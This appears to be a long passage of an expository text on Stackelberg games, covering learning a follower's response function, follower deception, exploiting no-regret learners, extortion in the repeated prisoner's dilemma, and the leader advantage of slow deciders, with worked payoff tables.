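| **Gains** | They affect each other in opposite directions, and the follower's actions are substitutes | Firm that sets a price after its rival has set a quantity |
| **Gains** | The players would otherwise have had to guess what the other would do | Friends choosing a café |
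| **Gains** | The leader gives up a way of exploiting him | Trust game, if the system must cooperate |
| **Gains** | The leader has to reveal an action that she would rather hide | Matching pennies with the coin showing |
| **Unaffected** | One action is best for him whatever the leader does | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **Unaffected** | The game is zero-sum, and the leader commits to her best odds | Matching pennies with even odds |
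| **Unaffected** | The leader's commitment creates a gain, and she keeps exactly all of it | U/D game with a commitment to D, trust game with the best odds |

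## Learning a hidden response function, and how a follower can misreport it

A leader who can't read the follower's response function and doesn't know his payoffs can still make trial commitments and watch how he responds. Here is the U/D game again.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose Row commits to D and sees R, then commits to U and sees L. Column must switch between R and L at some probability of D, so Row next tries playing D half the time, and keeps halving the range that contains the switch. After ten halvings the range is less than 0.001 wide. If she then settles on the lowest probability of D that has produced R, she gets within 0.001 of her Stackelberg value of 2.5.

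### Mapping the regions

Halving works because the commitments that make a given response best form a convex region. If a response is best against two commitments, it is also best against any average of them, because the follower's expected payoffs are averaged in the same way. The boundary between two regions is flat, and on it the follower is indifferent between the two responses. Once the leader knows all the boundaries, she can solve one linear program per response, just as if she knew his payoffs.

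With more actions, the boundaries are harder to find. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, give a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. Try commitments at random until each response has come up at least once.
2. Treat every commitment as a possible member of every response's region.
3. Pick a commitment that could still belong to the regions of two responses, and try it. The follower's answer will differ from at least one of the two. Search by halving along the line from this commitment to one that is known to produce that response, until a boundary turns up.
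4. Try commitments close to that point to find enough other points on the boundary to fix its position.
5. Rule out the commitments on the wrong side of the boundary, and go back to step 3 until no two regions overlap.

If the leader has d actions and the follower has k, the number of trials grows no faster than F·k·log k + d·k²·L. L is the number of bits needed to write down the best commitment exactly, and the smallest region the leader wants to find takes up a fraction 1/F of all commitments. The first term comes from the random trials and the second from the searches.

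The random trials are the weak point, because a response whose region takes up 0.2 per cent of the space takes 500 of them to find on average. Peng, Shen and colleagues point out in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (2019) that a region can be so small that the number of trials grows exponentially with L, even if the leader has only two actions.

With two actions, this is easy to avoid. The regions are intervals on a line, and once Row has tried both ends, any response she hasn't seen must lie between them. If its interval is 0.002 wide, repeatedly halving the range will hit it within nine trials, because after nine misses the remaining range would be narrower than the interval it contains.

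Peng and colleagues extend the idea to more actions by having the leader try the corners of each region as she currently understands it. If every corner produces the same response, so does every point between them. If one corner produces a different response, she has found a new one. The number of corners, which doesn't depend on L, then replaces the number of random trials in the bound. For a follower with ten actions, there are at most 660 corners if the leader has two actions, and at most about 1.8 million if she has ten.

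Peng and colleagues prove that in some games, any method needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of leader actions. Games with more structure are easier to learn. In a security game with n targets, their method needs a number of trials proportional to n³L, while the best earlier method needed about n^6.5·L.

### Keeping a margin

After ten halvings, Row's commitment is so close to the boundary that a slightly careless Column might play L. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) studies a harder case, in which followers respond to forecasts of the leader's action instead of her actual odds. Since the forecasts contain errors, a trial near a boundary may produce the wrong response, so the paper's algorithm makes the final commitment robust to such errors.

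In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured how much a safety margin lowers the leader's payoff. They used randomly generated games with several possible types of follower and payoffs between −1 and 1. Making the follower prefer the desired choices by 0.01 lowered the leader's payoff by 2 or 3 per cent. A margin of 0.1 lowered it by a third or more in small games and by about a fifth in larger ones.

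### Answering as if one had other payoffs

A margin protects the leader from small errors, but not from a follower who knows she is testing him. Suppose Column behaves throughout as if he would play R only when the probability of D is at least t. Row's best commitment is then to play D with probability t. She gets 2t + 3(1 − t) = 3 − t, and he gets t.

| t | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | What Column pretends to get from L against U |
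|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 (the truth) |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 2.01 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | no finite number is high enough |

Raising t from 1/2 to 1 doubles Column's payoff and eliminates Row's gain from committing to odds instead of a single action. To get exactly 1, Column would have to pretend to be indifferent when Row is certain to play D, and rely on her to choose D. He can avoid this by setting t to 0.99, which lowers his payoff by only 0.01.

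Lying lowers Column's payoff during the trials. He gets about 5.5 in total from the ten halvings if he answers honestly, but only about 3.0 if he answers as if t were 0.99, because he keeps having to play L against a high probability of D. Afterwards, the lie gets him 0.99 a round instead of 0.50, so he makes up the loss within six rounds. Letchford and colleagues rule out this kind of lying by assuming that the leader meets a new follower in every round, or one who cares only about the current round.

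### Which outcomes a follower can induce

Column's lie worked because Row still preferred 3 − t to anything else she thought she could get. More generally, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that a follower can induce a given commitment and response if and only if that pair gives the leader at least her maxmin value, the highest payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the follower does.

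Column can't push Row below that value, because she could always fall back on the odds that guarantee it. He could bring her down to it by choosing whatever response hurts her most, unless she makes the commitment he wants. But such answers might reveal that he is misreporting. If he played R when the probability of D was 60 per cent, L at 70 and R again at 80, Row would know that he wasn't best-responding to any payoffs. Birmpas and colleagues prove that whatever he can induce with arbitrary answers, he can also induce with answers that fit some table of payoffs.

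The follower can quickly calculate what to misreport if he knows the leader's payoffs. For each of his responses, he solves a linear program to find the leader's mixed strategy that maximises his own true payoff, subject to her getting at least her maxmin value. He picks the best of these strategies and constructs payoffs to report that make it her best commitment. Other commitments may look equally good to her, but he can remove these ties by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of his payoff, unless two of her actions tie for best against one of his responses.

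In Chicken, the leader's maxmin value is 1, which she gets by swerving. The follower can therefore induce his favorite outcome, in which she swerves and he goes straight. He only has to go straight in every trial, as if he preferred crashing to swerving, and accept any crashes until she learns to swerve. He then gets 4 instead of the 1 he would have got by answering honestly.

An example from Birmpas and colleagues, with a small number in it set to 0.01, resembles bargaining with somebody who exaggerates how well he could do elsewhere:

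| | Stay | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 0, 0.01 |

If the follower is honest, the leader plays U 99 per cent of the time, the most she can without making him leave. She gets 0.99 and he gets 0.01. If he acts as if leaving were worth 0.99 to him, she has to play D 99 per cent of the time, which reverses their payoffs.

Gan and colleagues use a version of the prisoner's dilemma to point out that the lie can also benefit both players. With the payoffs used earlier, an honest follower always defects, so the leader defects too and both get 1. Suppose he behaves as if mutual cooperation were worth 5.01 to him instead of 3, slightly more than the 5 he gets by defecting while she cooperates. He then appears willing to cooperate as long as she cooperates at least 99 per cent of the time. She commits to doing so, which gives her 3.02 and him 2.97.

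Such cases may explain why deception did little damage on average in the simulations by Gan and colleagues. Even a leader who believed every follower usually got nearly as much as she would have from honest ones, though her losses grew with the number of types a follower could imitate. Deception hurts the leader more in security games, where the interests of attacker and defender conflict more directly. Chen and colleagues describe a result that, under mild assumptions, an attacker's best lie is to imitate someone whose payoffs are exactly opposed to the defender's, which leaves the defender with only her maxmin value.

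### What the follower has to know

These calculations assume that the follower knows the leader's payoffs but she doesn't know his. Chen and colleagues show that he doesn't need to know hers in advance. He can report false payoffs, see which commitment she makes in response, and infer what she wants.

For example, Column could claim that L is always better for him than R, except that the two are equally good if Row is certain to play D. If Row then commits to D, Column learns that she prefers the outcome (D, R) to the best she can get when he plays L. By choosing such claims carefully, he can find his best lie in polynomial time and with a polynomial number of claims.

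The leader must not notice that the same follower keeps changing what he reports. Chen and colleagues have in mind online platforms, where one person can open many accounts and the platform tailors its prices or recommendations to each. They also assume the follower can check whether a given commitment is one of the leader's best, which avoids difficulties when she has several. They leave open what happens if he can see only the one she picks.

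### What the leader can do about it

The leader can make the lie less attractive by changing what she does when she hears it. Gan and colleagues give the example of a defender who can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher who attacks one of them. Black-market prices determine whether the poacher is type A or type B, and the two types are equally likely. Each cell gives the payoffs of the defender, type A and type B, in that order.

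| | Attack area 1 | Attack area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Patrol area 1** | 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1/3, 1 |
| **Patrol area 2** | −1, 3, 1 | 0.99, −1, −1 |

Against type A, the defender does best by patrolling area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives her 1/2 and the poacher 0. Against type B, she does best by patrolling it half the time, and both get 0. In each case the poacher is indifferent between the areas and attacks area 1, as the defender prefers. But if type A imitates type B, the defender patrols area 1 only half the time. Type A then attacks area 1 and gets 1, and the defender gets 0 whichever type she faces.

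She can prevent this by committing to a menu, which specifies her patrol odds for each type the poacher might appear to be. She keeps the same odds, except that she patrols area 1 slightly more often when the poacher appears to be type B, so that type B attacks area 2. This lowers her payoff against a real type B by only 0.005. A type A posing as type B would now have to attack area 2 as well and would lose 1/3 on average, so he does better to be honest. The defender averages 0.2475, whereas she could get only 0 if she had to use the same odds against both types.

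The menu works only if the poacher has to keep behaving like the type he pretends to be. If he can go back to his true best response once the defender has set her patrols, type A will imitate type B, then attack area 1 and get 1 after all. Gan and colleagues expect that a menu could still guarantee the leader as much as the best single commitment against all the types, but they leave this case to later work.

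The best menu is also hard to compute. With many types, it is NP-hard even to guarantee the leader much more than 1/n of the best possible payoff, where n is the number of types. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may randomise over the entries in her menu and requires that no type gain by lying. In an example with three equally likely types of poacher, a defender can average at most 1/3 with an ordinary menu but 2/3 with a randomised one. Under the randomised menu, a poacher who lies about his type cannot be sure of being sent to the area he wants to attack. These results assume that the leader knows the list of possible types. If the follower could have any payoffs, Birmpas and colleagues consider the best menu very challenging to compute.

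Row can also defend herself by being patient. Suppose Column values each round at 95 per cent of the one before. If he answers as if t were 0.99, he loses about 2.1 during the ten halvings and gains about 5.9 afterwards, both discounted to the first trial. If Row plays D for 30 rounds before she acts on his answers, his gain falls to about 1.3, which is less than his loss. Smaller lies might still benefit him, so she also needs a margin, and she loses half a unit in each round of delay. Chen and colleagues describe a framework, published by Nika Haghtalab and others in 2022, in which a patient leader can get truthful responses from a less patient follower.

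The leader can also commit to her whole learning algorithm. In Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, she discloses the algorithm, and a follower of unknown type chooses the sequence of actions that suits him best against it. The algorithm thus gives him a menu of long-run outcomes, and she designs it with each type's choice in mind. The best algorithm is quick to construct if it has to be a no-regret learner, whose average payoff approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. Without that restriction, the paper shows how to construct a nearly optimal one efficiently only if the game is small or there are few types. Disclosure doesn't always make up for the leader's lack of information, and the paper cites a proof that in some cases no equilibrium gives her the average payoff she could get if she knew each follower's payoffs.

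### If the leader can read the source code

A leader who can read the follower's program may not need any trials, since she may be able to work out from it how he would respond to every commitment. The lower bound of Peng and colleagues applies only to a leader who learns from responses alone. That includes a leader who has the program but finds it too complicated to understand and can only run copies of it, although she gives up far less in a simulated trial than in a real one.

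Reading the code also exposes any lie that the follower plans to drop later. If a program behaves as if t were 0.99 during the trials and then goes back to 1/2, Row can find the instruction that makes it switch, and Row can then commit to even odds.

But suppose the program plays R only when the probability of D is at least 0.99. Row's best commitment is still to play D 99 per cent of the time, even if a comment in the code lists Column's true payoffs. The condition found by Birmpas and colleagues therefore still holds, but it now describes what Column can achieve by openly choosing a response function. His responses no longer have to fit any table of payoffs, because Row can see that the program will carry them out.

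The leader has to be sure that the program she reads is the one that will run. In the prisoner's dilemma, a follower could show her a program that cooperates if she commits to cooperating at least 99 per cent of the time. Once she commits to 99 per cent, he could replace it with a program that defects. He would then get 4.96 instead of 2.97, and she would get 0.01.

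## Exploiting an agent that learns from experience

A leader who reads a follower's program may find no rule in it for responding to commitments. Many programs instead learn by recording how well each action would have done in earlier rounds and favouring those with good records. Such a program can still be predictable, because its next move depends on a history that the other player helps create. Researchers call the player who exploits this the optimizer, since she doesn't have to bind herself to anything.

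### Regret

Suppose an optimizer and a learner play the same game for T rounds. In round t, the optimizer plays aₜ, the learner plays bₜ, and the learner's payoff is u_L(aₜ, bₜ). The learner's regret is

max over b of Σ u_L(aₜ, b) − Σ u_L(aₜ, bₜ)

The first sum is what the learner would have earned by playing b in every round against the same moves by the optimizer. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, whatever the optimizer does, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

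A learner that always plays the action with the best record can be exploited. Suppose the learner in matching pennies wins when the coins match. It shows whichever side the optimizer has shown more often, or heads if there is a tie. The optimizer can then win every round by alternating between tails and heads, starting with tails. Over T rounds, the learner loses T units, although it would have broken even by always showing heads.

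No-regret algorithms usually avoid this by randomising when the actions' records are close. Multiplicative weights, for example, plays each action with probability proportional to e^(ησ), where σ is the total that the action would have earned so far and η is a small positive number.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies two special kinds of no-regret learner. One kind, the mean-based learner, gives almost no probability to an action whose total payoff so far is far below another action's. More exactly, if action i's total σᵢ is less than σⱼ − γT for some other action j, the learner plays i with probability at most γ, where γ approaches zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights and several other common algorithms are mean-based.

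A no-swap-regret learner meets a stricter standard. Its swap regret is

max over π of Σ [u_L(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − u_L(aₜ, bₜ)]

where π is any rule for replacing the learner's actions, such as "play Mid wherever I played Right, and leave the rest alone". This swap regret must also grow more slowly than T. Ordinary regret considers only rules that replace every action with the same one. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one.

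### Leading a learner with fixed odds

Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer who knows the game can get as close as she likes to an average of her Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. She only has to play the same odds in every round. The proof assumes that every action of the learner is strictly best against some odds she could play. The U/D game meets this condition:

| | L | R |
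|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose Column is a no-regret learner and Row plays U 49 per cent of the time. Column then loses 0.02 on average whenever he plays L instead of R. If his regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, he can play L in at most 50,000 of them. Row therefore averages at least 2.39 without announcing or signing anything.

With a wider margin, Column makes fewer mistakes. If Row plays U about 46.8 per cent of the time, L gives him 0.063 less per round than his best response, so he can play it in at most about 16,000 rounds. Row then averages at least 2.43. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that a suitable margin keeps her total shortfall from the Stackelberg value on the order of √(T·f), where f is the limit on the learner's regret, and that this rate is essentially the best possible.

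Row herself has a lot of regret. She averages 2.49 when she plays U 49 per cent of the time and Column plays R, but she would have averaged 3 by always playing U against the same moves. If she used a no-regret algorithm, she would soon play U almost every time, Column would learn to play L, and both would get about 1. Regret takes the other side's moves as given, so it doesn't count how a player's actions affect what the other side learns.

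The same problem arises with no-swap-regret learners. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that when two players both use such algorithms, at least one of them could gain a fixed amount per round by switching to the mixed strategy a Stackelberg leader would choose. This holds in almost every game where every equilibrium requires randomising.

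### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Against some learners, an optimizer can do better than any commitment by changing her behaviour partway through. In this example from Deng and colleagues, the optimizer picks the row and her payoff is listed first. This version uses 0.01 for a small number in the original.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
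| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if she commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives her −2. If she plays Bottom half the time or less, Left and Right each give her at most 0 on average. Her Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Against a mean-based learner, she plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the best record, breaking ties in her favour. The records and her total payoff then develop as follows:

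| After round | Left's record | Mid's record | Right's record | Optimizer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | 0 |
| 750 | −245 | −250 | 0 | 490 |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | 990 |

In the first phase, the optimizer plays Top, the learner plays Left, and the optimizer gets nothing. But each round of Top lowers Mid's record by 1. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within five rounds, while Mid's record takes the whole second phase to recover. In the meantime, the learner plays Right and the optimizer gets 2 each round.

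Right is the best response to even odds of Top and Bottom, and by the end the learner has seen each equally often. If the optimizer had mixed them evenly throughout, Right would have given her −2 as often as 2. Instead, she plays Top while the learner plays Left, which loses her nothing, and waits to play Bottom until the learner plays Right.

Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against any mean-based learner, with the 0.01 replaced by a number that shrinks as T grows. The optimizer's total is then about T, or 1 per round. In 2018, Mark Braverman and others had found a similar effect in auctions. A seller facing a buyer who uses a mean-based algorithm can earn more per round than the best one-time auction would bring in.

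The learner earns a total of 0 over the 1,000 rounds, and it could not have earned more by playing any single action in every round. It therefore has no regret, although the optimizer earned almost one unit more per round than a leader could get from a follower who sees her commitment.

### Learners that limit the optimizer to the Stackelberg value

The learner's swap regret in this example is large. The optimizer played Bottom in all 495 rounds where the learner played Right, so the learner would have earned 1 in each of those rounds by playing Mid. A no-swap-regret learner couldn't have kept making that mistake.

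Deng and colleagues prove that no optimizer can average more than her Stackelberg value against such a learner, apart from an amount that vanishes as T grows. The argument resembles the earlier one about the mediator, with the learner's own actions taking the place of the mediator's instructions:

1. For each action b, collect the rounds in which the learner played b. Let α_b be the proportions in which the optimizer played her actions in those rounds.
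2. If the learner played b often, b must be nearly a best response to α_b. Otherwise it would have gained a lot by replacing b with something better.
3. The optimizer's average in those rounds is therefore about what she would get by committing to α_b and having a follower respond with b. This can't be more than her Stackelberg value.
4. Her overall average is a weighted average over these groups of rounds, so it can't be more than that either.

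Any no-regret learner with only two actions is also a no-swap-regret learner. Swapping the two actions throughout would gain it exactly as much as always playing the first plus always playing the second, and neither of those gains can grow as fast as T. This is why Row can't average more than 2.5 against a no-regret Column, however she varies her play. Ordinary no-regret learning also holds the optimizer to her Stackelberg value in zero-sum games.

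For other games, Brown and colleagues give a linear program that computes the highest average payoff an optimizer could get against any no-regret learner. They construct a learning algorithm against which the optimizer reaches this maximum. In some games, the optimizer can't reach it against mean-based learners, because that would require the learner to play actions that are always worse than another.

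### How hard it is to find the best plan

Deng and colleagues describe planning against a mean-based learner as steering a point through a space. Each coordinate of the point is the record of one of the learner's actions, and each action by the optimizer moves the point in a fixed direction. The space is divided into regions according to which record is highest. The optimizer's payoff depends on which region the point is in and which way she moves it. They left open how to find the best route and whether a computer could always find it.

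*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method for choosing the optimizer's actions can always come within cT of the payoff from the best sequence, where c is a fixed positive number. This holds even if the optimizer knows the learner's algorithm and may randomise. The result applies to every deterministic mean-based learner whose γ shrinks fast enough, including multiplicative weights with a suitable η. In 2025, Angelos Assos and others proved a similar result for multiplicative weights and optimizers who don't randomise.

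The proof uses the known hard problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no two joined by a line. For each point, the optimizer has one action that activates it and another that harvests it. Activating a point raises the record of a learner action that rewards harvesting, and harvesting lowers that record again, much as in the two-phase plan. If she activates two joined points, the learner plays other actions that pay her nothing. A plan that earns a lot therefore gives a large set of points with no two joined.

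The theorem gives a learner little protection. It concerns the worst cases, in specially constructed games where the number of actions grows with T. The c in the proof is at most 1/48 when the optimizer's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast method that loses, say, 3 per cent of that range per round. An optimizer who can't find the best plan can still get close to her Stackelberg value by choosing her actions with fixed probabilities.

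In small games, the optimizer can find her best plan exactly. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose behaviour depends only on how often she has played each action. Its method works through the possible combinations of counts in order and keeps the best way of reaching each. Over 1,000 rounds, there are only about 500,000 combinations if she has two actions, but about 168 million if she has three.

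### When deceiving a learner pays

Ahmadi and colleagues count playing by fixed odds that everybody knows as honest, even if the other side can't predict the individual draws. They define the deception bonus as how much more payoff an optimizer can get from a learner by planning a sequence of actions than by playing the best fixed odds. A pool player who loses on purpose until his opponent agrees to play for money is seeking such a bonus.

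Most of their results concern a learner that always plays the action with the best record, like the one that lost every round of matching pennies. The bonus against this learner can be zero, for example if one action is always best for the learner. In other games the bonus grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Preparing to exploit the learner can also take many rounds. In one game where the optimizer has five actions, she can earn nothing until she has balanced several records exactly, and her only chance to earn anything comes in round 12,901 at the earliest.

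They also measured the bonus in games with payoffs drawn at random between −1 and 1, using 500 games for each setting. The bonus was much larger in zero-sum games, where it rose with the number of actions, than in other games, where it was consistently low. They suggest that more actions make a random game that isn't zero-sum more likely to have outcomes that suit both sides, which leaves less to gain by deception.

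The finding for zero-sum games depends on the learner's rule, and so does the difficulty of planning. Against a no-regret learner, the average bonus would shrink towards zero as the rounds went on. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that an optimizer facing such a learner in a zero-sum game can best-respond to its current odds in each round, and her total will fall short of the best possible by at most the learner's regret. By contrast, Ahmadi and colleagues prove that even approximating the best plan against the learner they study is NP-hard in zero-sum games.

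### When the optimizer doesn't know the learner's payoffs

So far the optimizer has known the learner's payoffs. Zhang and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, no method guarantees her Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner, even if she has narrowed the payoffs to two possibilities.

The U/D game illustrates the difficulty. Suppose Column is again one of two types. One has the payoffs in the table, and the other plays R only if Row plays U at most a quarter of the time. Row's Stackelberg value is 2.5 against the first type and 2.25 against the second. To find out which type she faces, she could play U 45 per cent of the time for a while and see whether he learns to play R.

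If the test takes up a tiny share of the rounds, a Column with the original payoffs can play L throughout. He loses 0.1 in each round of the test, but the total is so small that he still counts as a no-regret learner. Row concludes that he has the other payoffs and settles for 2.25 a round. If she makes the test a fixed share of the game, he would no longer count as a no-regret learner if he did this. But if he really has the other payoffs, she gets only 0.45 a round during the test instead of 2.25. Either way, she may fall short of her Stackelberg value by an amount that grows in proportion to T.

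She can do better if she knows more about how the learner updates. Zhang and colleagues give two examples. In the first, the learner has two actions and always shifts its odds towards whichever would have been better in the last round. The direction of the shift reveals its best response, so she can use binary search to look for the boundary where that response changes. In the second, she knows the formula the learner uses to adjust its odds, apart from some random noise, and can work backwards from the adjustments to the payoffs.

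The time this takes also depends on the learner's algorithm. The methods in the previous section assume that the follower best-responds to each trial commitment immediately. A learner may respond to its whole history instead, so the optimizer must repeat each commitment until it outweighs all the earlier ones. If each trial must last as long as all the earlier ones together, twenty trials take over 500,000 times as long as the first.

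Brown and colleagues show that this can be unavoidable. They construct games in which an optimizer facing a certain mean-based learner needs exponentially many rounds in the number of her actions to average close to her Stackelberg value. In the same games, polynomially many rounds are enough against any no-swap-regret learner. In a wide class of games, they are also enough against learners, such as online gradient descent, that have low regret over every stretch of rounds and not just over the whole game. These learners forget old experience sooner than the mean-based learner does, so the optimizer can lead them faster.

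### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

An optimizer can sometimes exploit an adapting opponent without planning against any particular learning algorithm. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that depend only on the previous round and force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that one player can impose this relation whatever the other does.

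With the payoffs used earlier, where mutual defection gives each player 1, an extortioner can enforce

(extortioner's average − 1) = χ · (co-player's average − 1)

where χ, the extortion factor, is at least 1. Whatever the two gain over mutual defection, the extortioner's gain is χ times the co-player's. The following rule does this for χ = 2:

| Last round | Extortioner's payoff | Co-player's payoff | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change in cooperation |
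|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| **Only the extortioner cooperated** | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| **Only the co-player cooperated** | 5 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| **Both defected** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the chance that the extortioner cooperates next, minus 1 if she cooperated last time. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because her rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. In every row, the change also equals one tenth of [(her payoff − 1) − 2 · (his payoff − 1)]. The expression in square brackets must therefore average zero too, which gives the relation for χ = 2. The argument doesn't depend on how the co-player chooses his moves, so he can't escape the relation.

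He can only choose how much there is to divide:

| Co-player's behaviour | Extortioner's average | Co-player's average |
|---|---|---|
| **Always defects** | 1 | 1 |
| **Cooperates half the time at random** | 2.47 | 1.74 |
| **Always cooperates** | 3.5 | 2.25 |

A co-player who gradually adjusts towards whatever gives him a higher payoff will cooperate more and more, until he cooperates every time with somebody who cooperates in only three rounds out of four. If χ is 1, the extortioner's rule can be tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. As χ grows, the payoffs when the co-player always cooperates approach 4.33 for the extortioner and 1 for him, the same payoffs as when a leader promises to reward cooperation one time in three. The extortioner is again the leader, and the co-player learns her rule from experience.

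### How people respond to extortion

The theory predicts that a co-player who cares only about his own payoff will give in. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested this in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* by matching people with either an extortioner or a generous co-player. The extortioners earned more than every one of their human opponents, but less than the generous co-players earned. People punished the extortioners by refusing to cooperate fully, although this also lowered their own payoffs.

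Under the relation that extortioners enforce, such punishment hurts the extortioner more than the co-player. In the example above, a co-player who goes from always cooperating to cooperating half the time loses about 0.5 per round, and the extortioner loses about 1. With a higher extortion factor, the extortioner's loss would be even larger relative to the co-player's.

People gave in more readily in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), where they played against computer programs. The extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one when the game was long enough and people knew that their opponent was a computer. After people had time to learn, they cooperated about equally with both strategies. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. Perhaps people see less point in punishing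 a program, which won't feel the punishment or change its behavior.

Human extortioners have had mixed success. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), co-players resisted people who behaved like extortioners by defecting, so the extortioners earned less than generous players unless the experimenters added a €10 bonus. Extortion paid better in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), where some players had more power than others. The 13 powerful players who became extortioners cooperated 37 per cent of the time, while their co-players cooperated 59 per cent of the time. These extortioners averaged 27.1 cents and their co-players 16.1 cents. The 16 powerful players who didn't extort averaged 22.1 cents, as did their co-players.

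D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort more than their share. They succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that giving in and continuing to extort were best responses to each other. In the other games, their attempts only caused cooperation to break down.

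## Why slow, ignorant or delegated decisions can act as commitments

A player who is slow to change her action can gain a leader's advantage without a contract or a threat. In the U/D game, suppose Column best-responds each day to Row's action from the day before, while Row can change her action only once every n days. Row has been playing D and Column has been playing R. If Row switches to U, she gets 3 on the first day and 1 a day after that, because Column moves to L. If she stays with D, she gets 2 a day. Over n days, U gives her n + 2 and D gives her 2n, so she prefers D whenever n is more than 2, even if she looks no further ahead than her next chance to change.

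A Row who binds herself to D early can never drop it, whereas a Row who revises slowly can drop it at her next revision and may not have moved first. The slow Row leads because each of her choices lasts long enough for Column's response to determine its payoff.

She can still choose badly even if she is slow. If she picks the best response to Column's latest action at each revision, she will choose U, he will switch to L, and she will then get 1 a day.

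### When both sides are learning

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) analyses two parties that learn at different speeds. A decision-maker uses a statistical model to judge people, who adjust what they show the model. Earlier work assumed that people respond at once to every new model, which makes the decision-maker the leader. In this paper, the decision-maker can choose to update either more or less often than the people do.

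If the faster side changes its strategy enough times between the slower side's moves, it gets close to its best response before the slower side moves again. The slower side therefore learns what each choice is worth after the other has responded. Under some conditions on the payoffs and learning methods, play approaches the Stackelberg outcome with the slower side as leader. For example, an email provider that keeps the same spam filter for months leads the spammers, but the spammers lead if they change their emails once a week and the provider retrains its filter every few hours.

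Zrnic and colleagues cite a case in which ride-sharing drivers led a fast algorithm. The drivers logged off together, the algorithm raised fares in response to the apparent shortage, and the drivers logged back on.

The faster side can also benefit from this arrangement. In a simple case of their linear model, a lender predicts applicants' reliability by multiplying a score by a weight θ. The correct weight is 1 if nobody inflates the score, but applicants can inflate it by any amount μ up to 2 without becoming more reliable. Applicants gain μθ, and the lender's avoidable loss is ½[(1 − θ)² + μ²θ²].

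| | Inflation μ | Weight θ | Applicants' gain | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lender leads** | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Applicants lead** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the lender leads, applicants inflate their scores by the full 2 whatever positive weight it puts on them, so it gains nothing by leading. If the applicants lead, they know that when they inflate by μ, the lender will respond with a weight of 1/(1 + μ²). Inflating by more than 1 would reduce the weight so much that they would be worse off, so they stop at 1, and both sides do better than when the lender leads.

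The model treats the applicants as a single player. One applicant among thousands couldn't affect the weight and would still inflate by 2, so the applicants would have to coordinate, as the drivers did.

The faster side also has the advantage in zero-sum games, where following is never worse than leading. If both sides prefer to lead and can choose their speed, each has a reason to slow down. Zrnic and colleagues note that this might prevent any interaction.

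### The Red King effect

Biologists have a similar result about species that evolve at different speeds. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King effect*, studied mutualisms, in which two species both benefit from their association but their interests may conflict over how the benefits are divided. They found that the slower-evolving species can get the larger share. Biologists had usually expected fast evolution to be an advantage, as it is for a parasite that has to keep ahead of its host's defences (the Red Queen effect).

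Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, set out the game behind this result, in which k is at least 0 and less than 2:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | k, k | 1, 2 |

Members of species 1 play A or B, and members of species 2 play C or D. Strategies that do better than their species' average become more common, and this can happen faster in one species than in the other. Evolution ends either at (A, C), which species 1 prefers, or at (B, D), which species 2 prefers. So members of species 1 insist on a larger share by playing A, and members of species 2 do so by playing D. If k is between 1 and 2, each species ranks the outcomes the way a driver in Chicken does.

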